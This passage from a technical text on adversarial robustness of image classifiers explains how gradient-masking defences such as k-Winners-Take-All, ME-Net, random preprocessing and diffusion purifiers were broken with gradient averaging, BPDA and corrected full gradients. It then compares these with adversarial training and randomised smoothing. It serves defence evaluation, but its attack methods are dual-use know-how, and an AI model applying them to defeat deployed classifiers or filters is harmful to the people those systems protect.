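Xiao, Zhong and Zheng built their defence, k-Winners-Take-All, into the network itself. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. If a layer produces 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k is 2, the next layer receives 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image can put the third value ahead of the second, and the next layer then receives 5, 0, 3.01 and 0. With many such switches in every layer, the network's output jumps as the image changes, so the gradient at an image describes the output only for images very close to it.

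In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences. They included k-Winners-Take-All because its designers masked the gradient on purpose. The original evaluation had used transfer attacks and gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, but no query attacks. Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, which found some adversarial examples, apparently by chance, while the loss jumped up and down.

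They then averaged the gradient over many points around the image:

g(x) ≈ average over δ of ∇ₓL(x + δ)

where δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the perturbation budget. The jumps that mislead a single gradient largely cancel out over 20,000 such points, and the overall slope remains. After 100 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from the 13.1% that the defence's designers reported to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

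The same type of network has over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the benefit of that training. The attack worked because the network still has a gradient between jumps. Averaging gradients would not help against the rounded 100-pixel model, because its gradients between jumps are all zero.

### ME-Net

ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image with matrix estimation, which fills in missing numbers in a table from the table's overall pattern. The classifier trains on the reconstructed images. Yang and colleagues tested it against BPDA and against attacks from many random starting points, but they did not average the gradient over different deletions.

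When Tramèr and colleagues repeated the BPDA attack, the defence kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50% when combined with adversarial training. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, which reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. As with k-Winners-Take-All, the combined defence was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used during training had been too weak.

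This result also bears on the requirement that g(x) differ greatly from x. Tramèr and colleagues found that the reconstruction hardly filled in the missing pixels, so the classifier received something close to the randomly masked image, which is far from the original. Yet the attack still worked when the identity replaced the whole defence on the backward pass. When they used the identity only for the reconstruction and differentiated exactly through the deletion, the attack became slightly less effective. A large difference between input and output therefore doesn't guarantee that BPDA will fail, and a more exact derivative doesn't always improve an attack.

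Some of ME-Net's remaining accuracy did not come from blocking the gradient. With the preprocessor removed, the classifier was still moderately robust, and Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures seems to have made the classifier rely somewhat less on small details.

### How randomness raises the cost

Adding noise to the 100-pixel model's scores can make an attack take more work without making the model safer. Suppose the defender of the rounded version adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. An attacker can find the sign of a pixel's weight by moving that pixel by 0.05, which changes the score by 0.005. The standard deviation of the noise is ten times as large as this change.

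Averaging n answers reduces the noise to 0.05/√n. The attacker needs the difference between two averages, one before the move and one after it, and its noise is

0.05 · √(2/n)

With n = 800, this is 0.0025, or half the signal, and the attacker gets about 98 of the 100 signs right. But the attack now needs 101 × 800 = 80,800 queries, compared with 101 without noise.

This protection is strong only if the attacker uses a poor method. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) moves all 100 pixels at once in random directions, which typically changes the score by about 0.1 between the two measurements, while the noise in their difference is only 0.07. To get 80 signs right, which is enough to flip the label, SPSA needs about 140 queries without noise and about 210 with it. The defence therefore multiplies the number of queries by 1.5 for SPSA, compared with 800 for the poorer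 method.

A white-box attacker needs no queries, because the noise doesn't depend on the pixels and leaves the published weights unchanged. The noise also almost never restores the correct label, because the attacked image still has an average score of −0.5, ten standard deviations below zero.

### The limits of random preprocessing

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested the common belief that randomness at least forces an attacker to use EOT. They repeated earlier attacks on random defences with a single random draw per step. Against random resizing and padding, the original EOT attack computed 30,000 gradients per image, while the attack without EOT succeeded on every image with 200. Against one of Guo and colleagues' random transformations, the number fell from 30,000 to 1,000, with 99.0% success.

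They explain that an attack with many small steps already does some averaging, because each step uses a new random draw and the errors in different steps partly cancel. They conclude that most such defences aren't random enough to stop even an ordinary attack. EOT helps only when the randomness is large.

Greater randomness can delay attackers. BaRT, which draws on 25 transformations with random settings, lasted about three years before other researchers broke it with a complicated adaptive attack. But the randomness also reduces the classifier's accuracy, so the defender has to train the classifier to ignore the transformations. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because if a classifier gives the same answer whatever the random draw, the defence has no effect on an adversarial example either.

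Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the classifier reports the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to the input. The defender can then move the decision threshold to compensate for the shift, and can also take a majority vote over many draws. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack.

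For a budget of 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following percentages. The last column shows the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of these, correct under attack | Of all inputs, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, threshold moved | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
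| Threshold moved, majority of many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Under Gao and colleagues' definition, the random shift improves robustness from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the gain disappears as the defender restores normal accuracy. In the last column, the defence never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. Robustness appears to improve because the noise makes the classifier fail on many fragile inputs before any attack. This is a one-dimensional example, so it doesn't prove that random preprocessing can never help with photographs.

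### Purification with generative models

Purification replaces the attacked picture with a similar one that is more probable under a generative model. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, did this with 1,500 small random steps, each nudging the picture towards higher probability. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of eight brightness levels, accuracy was 84.1% without an attack and 54.9% under BPDA with EOT. They listed 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training when attacked with projected gradient descent. Purification with 100 steps or fewer gave almost no protection.

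DiffPure, by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from pictures. It first mixes the image x with random noise:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The defender chooses α so that the noise masks the attacker's small changes but leaves the main content recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues reported better robustness than the best adversarial training and purification methods, "often by a large margin".

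DiffPure is differentiable in principle, but backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a two-gigabyte model can require up to 25 gigabytes of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most earlier purification papers therefore treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. Nie and colleagues did use full gradients, but computed them with a numerical method whose accuracy depends on its equation solver.

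### Errors in the exact gradients

An attacker can save memory by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the other values on the backward pass. This technique, called checkpointing, gives an exact gradient if the recomputation matches the original run. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined the programs that earlier researchers had used for this and found faults in all of them.

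One likely fault was that a widely used software library rounded the time values on the forward pass, so the backward pass could call the denoising network with slightly different time values. Many attacks also averaged too few random draws. In guided purifiers, which repeatedly compare the emerging picture with the input, the programs left out the part of the gradient that passes through the comparison.

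Earlier tests also usually judged each adversarial image by a single random purification. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had pointed out that this underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. It counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues used this worst-case measure with ten purifications and added a majority vote over the same number.

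The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of eight brightness levels. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.06% on the worst-case measure and 91.02% by majority vote.

| Gradient | Worst of ten purifications | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Full gradient, *DiffHammer* program | 36.91 | – |
| Full gradient, corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 |

Attacks using the supposedly exact gradient did worse than attacks using the crude approximation until Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradient. The *DiffHammer* run used projected gradient descent and the others used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers had therefore partly been measuring accidental gradient masking caused by faults in their own attack software.

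The clearest case is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. The entire gradient therefore passes through the comparison that the software ignored. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. When Kassis and colleagues included the comparison in the gradient calculation, they measured 2.73% on the worst-case measure and 25.78% by majority vote.

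The worst-of-ten test and a majority vote can give very different results. If each purification of an image has an independent 10% chance of causing an error, the image fails the worst-of-ten test 65% of the time, but a majority vote would almost always classify it correctly. The worst-of-ten test suits a defender who purifies each input once and lets people try again. Hill and colleagues had argued that random defences should average many predictions, so that bad luck alone doesn't count as a successful attack. By that standard, DiffPure keeps about 39% accuracy, far below its original claims but well above zero.

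Kassis and colleagues reduced even the majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% with an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. This attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the maximum change per pixel, so its results are not comparable with the 39%. It also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%. The attack therefore exposes a weakness to unfamiliar kinds of change and provides little evidence about blocked gradients.

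### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms part of Qiu and colleagues' argument. It compared how several purifiers respond to small changes and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean pictures. BPDA is therefore much less effective against diffusion purifiers when it uses the identity as a stand-in for the purifier. But an attack that uses the true gradient can still break a defence that resists this stand-in, as happened with DiffPure.

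Attackers have also made the true gradient easier to obtain. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides exact gradients for purifiers based on diffusion models and for energy-based purifiers such as Hill and colleagues'. Designers have started to test their defences with full gradients too. *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise in a diffusion purifier, uses a process short enough to compute full gradients through, and averages them over 20 draws.

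The evidence for other new purifiers is weaker. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification and gives the attacker every detail, including the random seed. But its adaptive attack uses BPDA, which computes the gradient through a stand-in for the purifier. If the stand-in differs greatly from the purifier, extra attack steps won't correct the gradient. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, and substantially better results for its own purifier.

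*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents from manipulated images on web pages. The attack differentiates through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running it for longer on 20 shopping pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15. The sample is small, but the second result suggests that even a careful attack with full gradients can overstate a purifier's robustness if stopped too early.

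### When a slower attack counts as security

Qiu and colleagues are right that a defence can add security by making attacks require more computation, and purification does this far more than rounding does. In *Keep It Real*, a successful attack on a diffusion purifier with only nine steps occupied two high-end A100 processors for two days. The attack started with 64 images, so it took about an hour and a half of processor time per image, which some attackers would not be willing to spend.

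But a defence should be judged by how much computation the best attack needs, and a defender usually knows only how much the attacks tried so far need. Xie and colleagues had thought it impossible to attack all the patterns of their random resizing, yet within five years an attack using 200 gradients defeated it. Qiu and colleagues' table has the same weakness, because it measures how much extra layers slow down an attack that isn't designed to handle them.

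The defender's computation matters too. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost none for the user, but purification has no such advantage. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks, and the defender has to run it on every image, attacked or not. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step computes 1,000 gradients. If each gradient takes as much computation as four purifications, making one adversarial image takes as much as purifying 4,000 ordinary ones. That number falls to 400 if the defender takes a majority vote over ten purifications of each image. A busy service would quickly process more images than either figure.

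Whether an attack takes too much computing to be worthwhile depends on the value of the adversarial image. Someone who wants a single image to pass a filter may be able to use it thousands of times, which would justify 20 hours of computing. Kassis and colleagues note that spammers and phishers can resubmit a failed input as often as they like, whereas a login system can block an attacker after a few attempts.

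Slowing an attack protects a model when the image loses its value before the attacker can finish, or when the computing time costs more than each success is worth. A defender who relies on this has to estimate these times and values, and revise the estimates whenever someone publishes a faster attack.

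## Defences that leave the gradient usable

If a model makes no errors within the perturbation budget, its defender doesn't need to estimate how long an attack would take. Katzir and Elovici claimed in 2018 that no defence could achieve this while keeping its gradient computable. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are evidence against that claim. Adversarial training has withstood attacks since 2017, though only for some images, and randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness.

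### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem and the defender's as a single formula:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the defender brings the expression close to zero, the loss is low for every permitted change, so no attack within the budget succeeds, whether or not the attacker uses the gradient.

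Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight brightness levels, they trained as follows:

1. Start from a random point within eight levels of each training image.
2. Take seven signed gradient steps of two levels each, projecting back into the budget.
3. Compute the weight gradient on the resulting images and adjust the weights.

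The worst change δ* depends on the weights, and step 3 ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut for smooth losses:

∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their losses have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

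A variation on the 100-pixel model shows what this training changes. In the original image, every pixel differs from 0.5 by 0.05. Add ten pixels that differ from 0.5 by 0.4, and give them weights of 0.1 with matching signs. The weak pixels contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the score and the strong ones 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 110 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and the label flips. If training sets the weights of the weak pixels to zero, the score starts at 0.4, but the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1, so the attack fails even though the attacker can read the gradient exactly. The drawback is that the model no longer uses the weak pixels, which were useful evidence on unaltered images.

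The real network also lost accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, scoring 87.3% compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. A 20-step attack using the network's own gradient reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Adversarial examples made on other networks were less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.2% when they were made on a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they were made on an ordinarily trained copy.

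Robust networks also have to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same design classified well when trained without the attack.

Later attacks have hardly lowered the CIFAR-10 result. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in their 2018 study, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 44.04%. Replacing the gradient broke most of the other defences in the 2018 study, but it does not help an attacker here because the original evaluation already used a working gradient.

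### Current results and their cost

RobustBench tests each classifier with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks that researchers design for a particular model, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, the list's highest figure for CIFAR-10 by that measure came from a network by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A vision transformer that is not on the list did slightly better. Wu, Song and colleagues trained it on a mixture of real and generated images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

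On ImageNet, the leaderboard's top AutoAttack result belongs to Swin-L, a transformer, with an added component called MeanSparse (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher figure for a network that is not on the leaderboard. The table gives accuracies in percent under maximum-change budgets.

| Network | Dataset | Budget | Unaltered images | Under attack |
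|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Leaderboard's best, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| One-billion-parameter transformer, 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

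These results show that a defence can leave the gradient usable without being easy to overcome. However, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images remain vulnerable to changes that most people would barely notice.

Part of that quarter may be impossible to recover. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that fooled their network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A person would therefore score about 90% on this test. Their projections for larger networks and datasets also levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

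Training their actual network took over 10²¹ operations and 300 million synthetic images. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues saved computation by training first on small images with a single-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with three steps. Their largest run still took about 15 times as much computation as the previous best ImageNet model. Unlike purification, adversarial training adds no computation when the finished network classifies an image, except what a larger network requires.

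The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to measure, because the best robust networks differ from ordinary ones in size and training data. Bunzel compared robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The robust networks were on average less accurate on unaltered images, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

The leaderboard also contains a small test of adding gradient blocking to adversarial training. MeanSparse sets a value inside a trained network to its average when the two are close. Like rounding, this creates flat stretches where the derivative is zero. The next table compares three adversarially trained networks with and without MeanSparse, using figures from the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

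| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse seemed to help all three networks, but when the attacker used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), they did slightly worse than without MeanSparse. The 62.12% for ImageNet is an AutoAttack result for a network that also uses MeanSparse, so it may be a few points too high.

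### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, since a better attack might still lower an adversarially trained model's measured accuracy. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, labels the noisy picture with a classifier f, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the vote. Suppose f returns the winning label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

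R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

changes the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If all the other labels together have probability 1 − p_A, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with every correctly labelled noisy picture on one side. If the noise stays on the correct side with probability p_A, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from the original picture. Moving the picture by less than that distance leaves more than half of the noisy pictures on the correct side, so the majority vote does not change. The proof shows that no other boundary shape would lose more votes to a move of the same length.

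In the 100-pixel model, the weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so noise of 0.25 per pixel gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25. A score of 0.5 is two standard deviations above zero, which gives p_A = 97.7% and R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. This radius is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which changes every pixel by 0.05. The certificate doesn't cover a change of 0.1 per pixel, which has a Euclidean length of 1.0 and flips the label.

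Rounding the pixels to multiples of 0.05 after adding the noise barely changes p_A, so the certified radius stays close to 0.5 even though f now has no useful gradient. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to f, which on its own fails against a change of length 0.26.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker searches for a change, so it holds against gradient attacks, query attacks and methods not yet invented. The defender also hides nothing, since averaging over noise gives the vote a smooth gradient that an attacker can estimate with Expectation over Transformation. Earlier random preprocessors also added noise, but no theorem established how much protection it gave.

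The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. Even if f gives the same label to 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure also combine a diffusion model with a classifier, but their reported accuracies depended on which attacks researchers had tried.

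The certified radius is small, however. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. A radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by only a third of one brightness level. The 71% certified here and the 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues measured under attack therefore represent very different degrees of protection.

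Other methods directly certify robustness to any change that stays within a fixed limit per pixel value. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes a small network with a proven accuracy of at least 32.24% at a limit of 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. The true figure lies between the two, so a hidden gradient can inflate the AutoAttack result by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

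### Flatness over the whole budget

A robust classifier's score can't fall far anywhere within the perturbation budget, so it must be fairly flat there. A flat function has a small gradient, so robustness can look like gradient blocking. The difference is that a robust classifier's score is fairly flat across the whole budget, while gradient blocking may flatten it only close to the input.

If the correct class leads by a score of m and the attacker's budget is ε, the label is safe only if the average slope in the worst direction is below m/ε. For the original 100-pixel image, that is

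0.5 / 0.1 = 5

Here the slope is how much the score falls per unit of change when every pixel moves by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. It equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is twice the largest slope the defender can allow.

Rounding makes the slope zero at the image. But the score still falls from 0.5 to −0.5 over a change of 0.1, so the average slope over the budget is still 1.0/0.1 = 10. The gradient is zero because rounding keeps the score constant within 0.025 of the image, and it doesn't show how the score changes beyond that distance.

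A steep gradient at one point doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable either. Suppose the score falls at a slope of 50 for the first 0.005 and then levels off. It drops by only 0.25, so an image that started at 0.5 keeps its label.

Dividing all the weights by two lowers the slope from 10 to 5, but it also lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25, so the permitted slope falls to 2.5. The defender therefore has to lower the slope relative to the score. The 110-pixel model did this by dropping its weak pixels. Its slope fell from 11 to 1, while the permitted slope fell only from 9 to 4.

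A gradient that an attacker can easily follow also does not show how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of projected gradient descent attacks on small clothing-image classifiers. Networks trained against budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 had substantially different robust accuracies, but during the attacks their average loss rose in much the same way and their successive gradients agreed to a similar degree.

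### Input-gradient regularisation

Ross and Doshi-Velez, whose simple attack on distilled networks appeared earlier, proposed to make networks flatter by penalising the gradient during training:

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training must differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes an extra backward pass. An attacker can still calculate the gradient, but an attack that uses it should do less damage.

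For a small maximum-change budget, this is closely related to adversarial training. If the loss is nearly straight within the budget, its inner maximum is approximately

L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training on a straight loss therefore also penalises the gradient, although it measures the gradient's size differently.

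Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their networks resisted examples made on other models, and that examples made on their networks were effective at fooling the other models. People judged their networks' mistakes more reasonable than those of other networks. This suggests that the penalty changed what the networks had learned. But resistance to transferred examples is weak evidence of resistance to white-box attacks.

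The penalty measures the gradient only at the training images, so a network can satisfy it by being flat there and steep a short distance away. The penalty also applies to the loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For the 100-pixel image, the usual loss has a gradient of length 0.38. If training multiplies every weight by ten, the score rises to 5 and the length falls to 0.067. The network still labels every image as before, and a budget just over 0.05 is still enough to flip the label of this image. Defensive distillation shrank gradients in the same way. Training limits this effect, because a very confident network has a very large loss on each image it gets wrong.

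RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has no network trained with exactly this penalty, so the nearest evidence comes from three related methods:

- *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) trains the gradients to resemble natural images. Its accuracy under attack is 0.26%.
- *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) penalises rapid changes in the gradient near each image, and keeps 38.50%.
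- *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) searches the budget for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line, and penalises both that departure and the slope. It keeps 52.84%.

The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and design. Still, the ranking fits the flatness calculation, since the most successful method controls the loss across the whole perturbation budget, while the least successful controls only how the gradient looks.

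### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also produce a network that masks its gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 for ImageNet networks trained on single-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues found the same problem on smaller images. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained with the fast gradient sign method overfitted to the narrow set of examples that method produces and were not at all robust to projected gradient descent. The loss is often close enough to linear at small budgets that one step finds nearly the same examples as many steps.

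Suppose that, in the attack direction, the score falls from 0.5 to −0.3 halfway through the budget and climbs back to 0.4 at the end. A single full-length step lands where the answer is correct, so the training loss is low, but an attacker who stops halfway succeeds.

Single-step training remains attractive because it takes much less computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made it work by starting each step from a random point, and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes. RobustBench lists its accuracy under attack as 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' larger network. But training could suddenly fail, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a single pass over the data, accuracy under projected gradient descent could fall to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stayed high.

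The paper's remedy is to run a multi-step attack on a few training images at intervals and stop when accuracy collapses. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tries to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random change within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way, so it discourages the curvature that makes a single step miss. RobustBench lists this method at 43.93%.

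The two-stage training of Wang, Li and colleagues is another way to use attacks that need little computation. In a trial on ImageNet, single-step training followed by a short period of three-step training gave 52.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. When the second period also used single steps, accuracy was 50.6%. Using three steps from the beginning also gave 52.5%, but took twice as much computation.

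Even multi-step training can leave a gradient that misleads attackers who use a different distance measure. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for their digit classifier under Euclidean changes of up to 4.5, but the Square Attack later defeated it at 2.5.

### Masking in TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is among the most widely used forms of adversarial training, and both of the best CIFAR-10 networks above use it. It trains with the loss

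L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The KL divergence measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The correct label appears only in the first term, and β sets the weight of stability relative to ordinary accuracy. On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 53.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes masks the gradient even though it uses a multi-step attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. The table compares the accuracies, in percent, of a normal run and an unstable one.

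| Test | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| Projected gradient descent, ten steps | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable network does better on unaltered images and under the ten-step attack, but is only about half as robust. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one that did best against projected gradient descent would choose the less robust of these two.

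Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under the ten-step attack than under the Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, they found the following numbers of unstable runs out of ten.

| Weight β | 128 images per batch | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
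| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller learning rates also made training more stable. With β = 3 and 128 images per batch, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01.

They suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. In some passes over the training data, the unstable network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the KL term jumped repeatedly while that of the ordinary loss stayed steady. This supports their view that the instability comes from comparing the network's outputs with each other.

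To detect the problem during training, they use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked image xᵏ, it is

FOSC = max over δ of ⟨ x + δ − xᵏ, ∇ₓL(xᵏ) ⟩

where the brackets multiply the two lists pixel by pixel and add up the results. It estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss by following the gradient at the point it has reached. A low value normally means that the attack has converged, and in the unstable runs the value rose sharply. It wouldn't detect every kind of masking, though. In the rounded 100-pixel model the gradient is zero, so the value is zero as well, even though the attack has found nothing.

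Some unstable networks recovered without help. Their accuracy on unaltered training images dipped slightly and FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues therefore recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold, so that training can recover without restarting. A defender can also choose a larger β, larger batches or a smaller learning rate, or discard an unstable run and retrain.

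The leading CIFAR-10 results do not depend on a ten-step test. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 and batches of at least 1,024 images, and Wu and colleagues used β = 3 and batches of 1,024. Both measured final accuracy with AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack that exposed the unstable networks.

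## Tests for telling a hidden gradient from a robust model

As the unstable TRADES networks showed, high accuracy under attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart using warning signs, standard sets of attacks and measurements of the gradient.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a failed search. Each one conflicts with something that should hold for a good attack.

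1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one. With full access to the model, many steps should do better, so the longer attack has probably got stuck where no small step raises the loss.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the gradient must be leading the white-box attack astray.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. An attacker with that freedom could replace the picture with one of something else, so every attack should succeed.
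4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 points or more within the budget. Blind guessing should not beat a search that knows which way to go.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, and a much larger budget should allow many more successes.

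In the rounded 100-pixel model, projected gradient descent from the original image shows three of these signs. The attack never moves the image, so it fails at every budget, even an unlimited one, while a query attack that moves pixels by 0.05 succeeds. Two other comparisons would not reveal the problem. One step does no better than many, because both fail completely, and random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel almost never flip the label.

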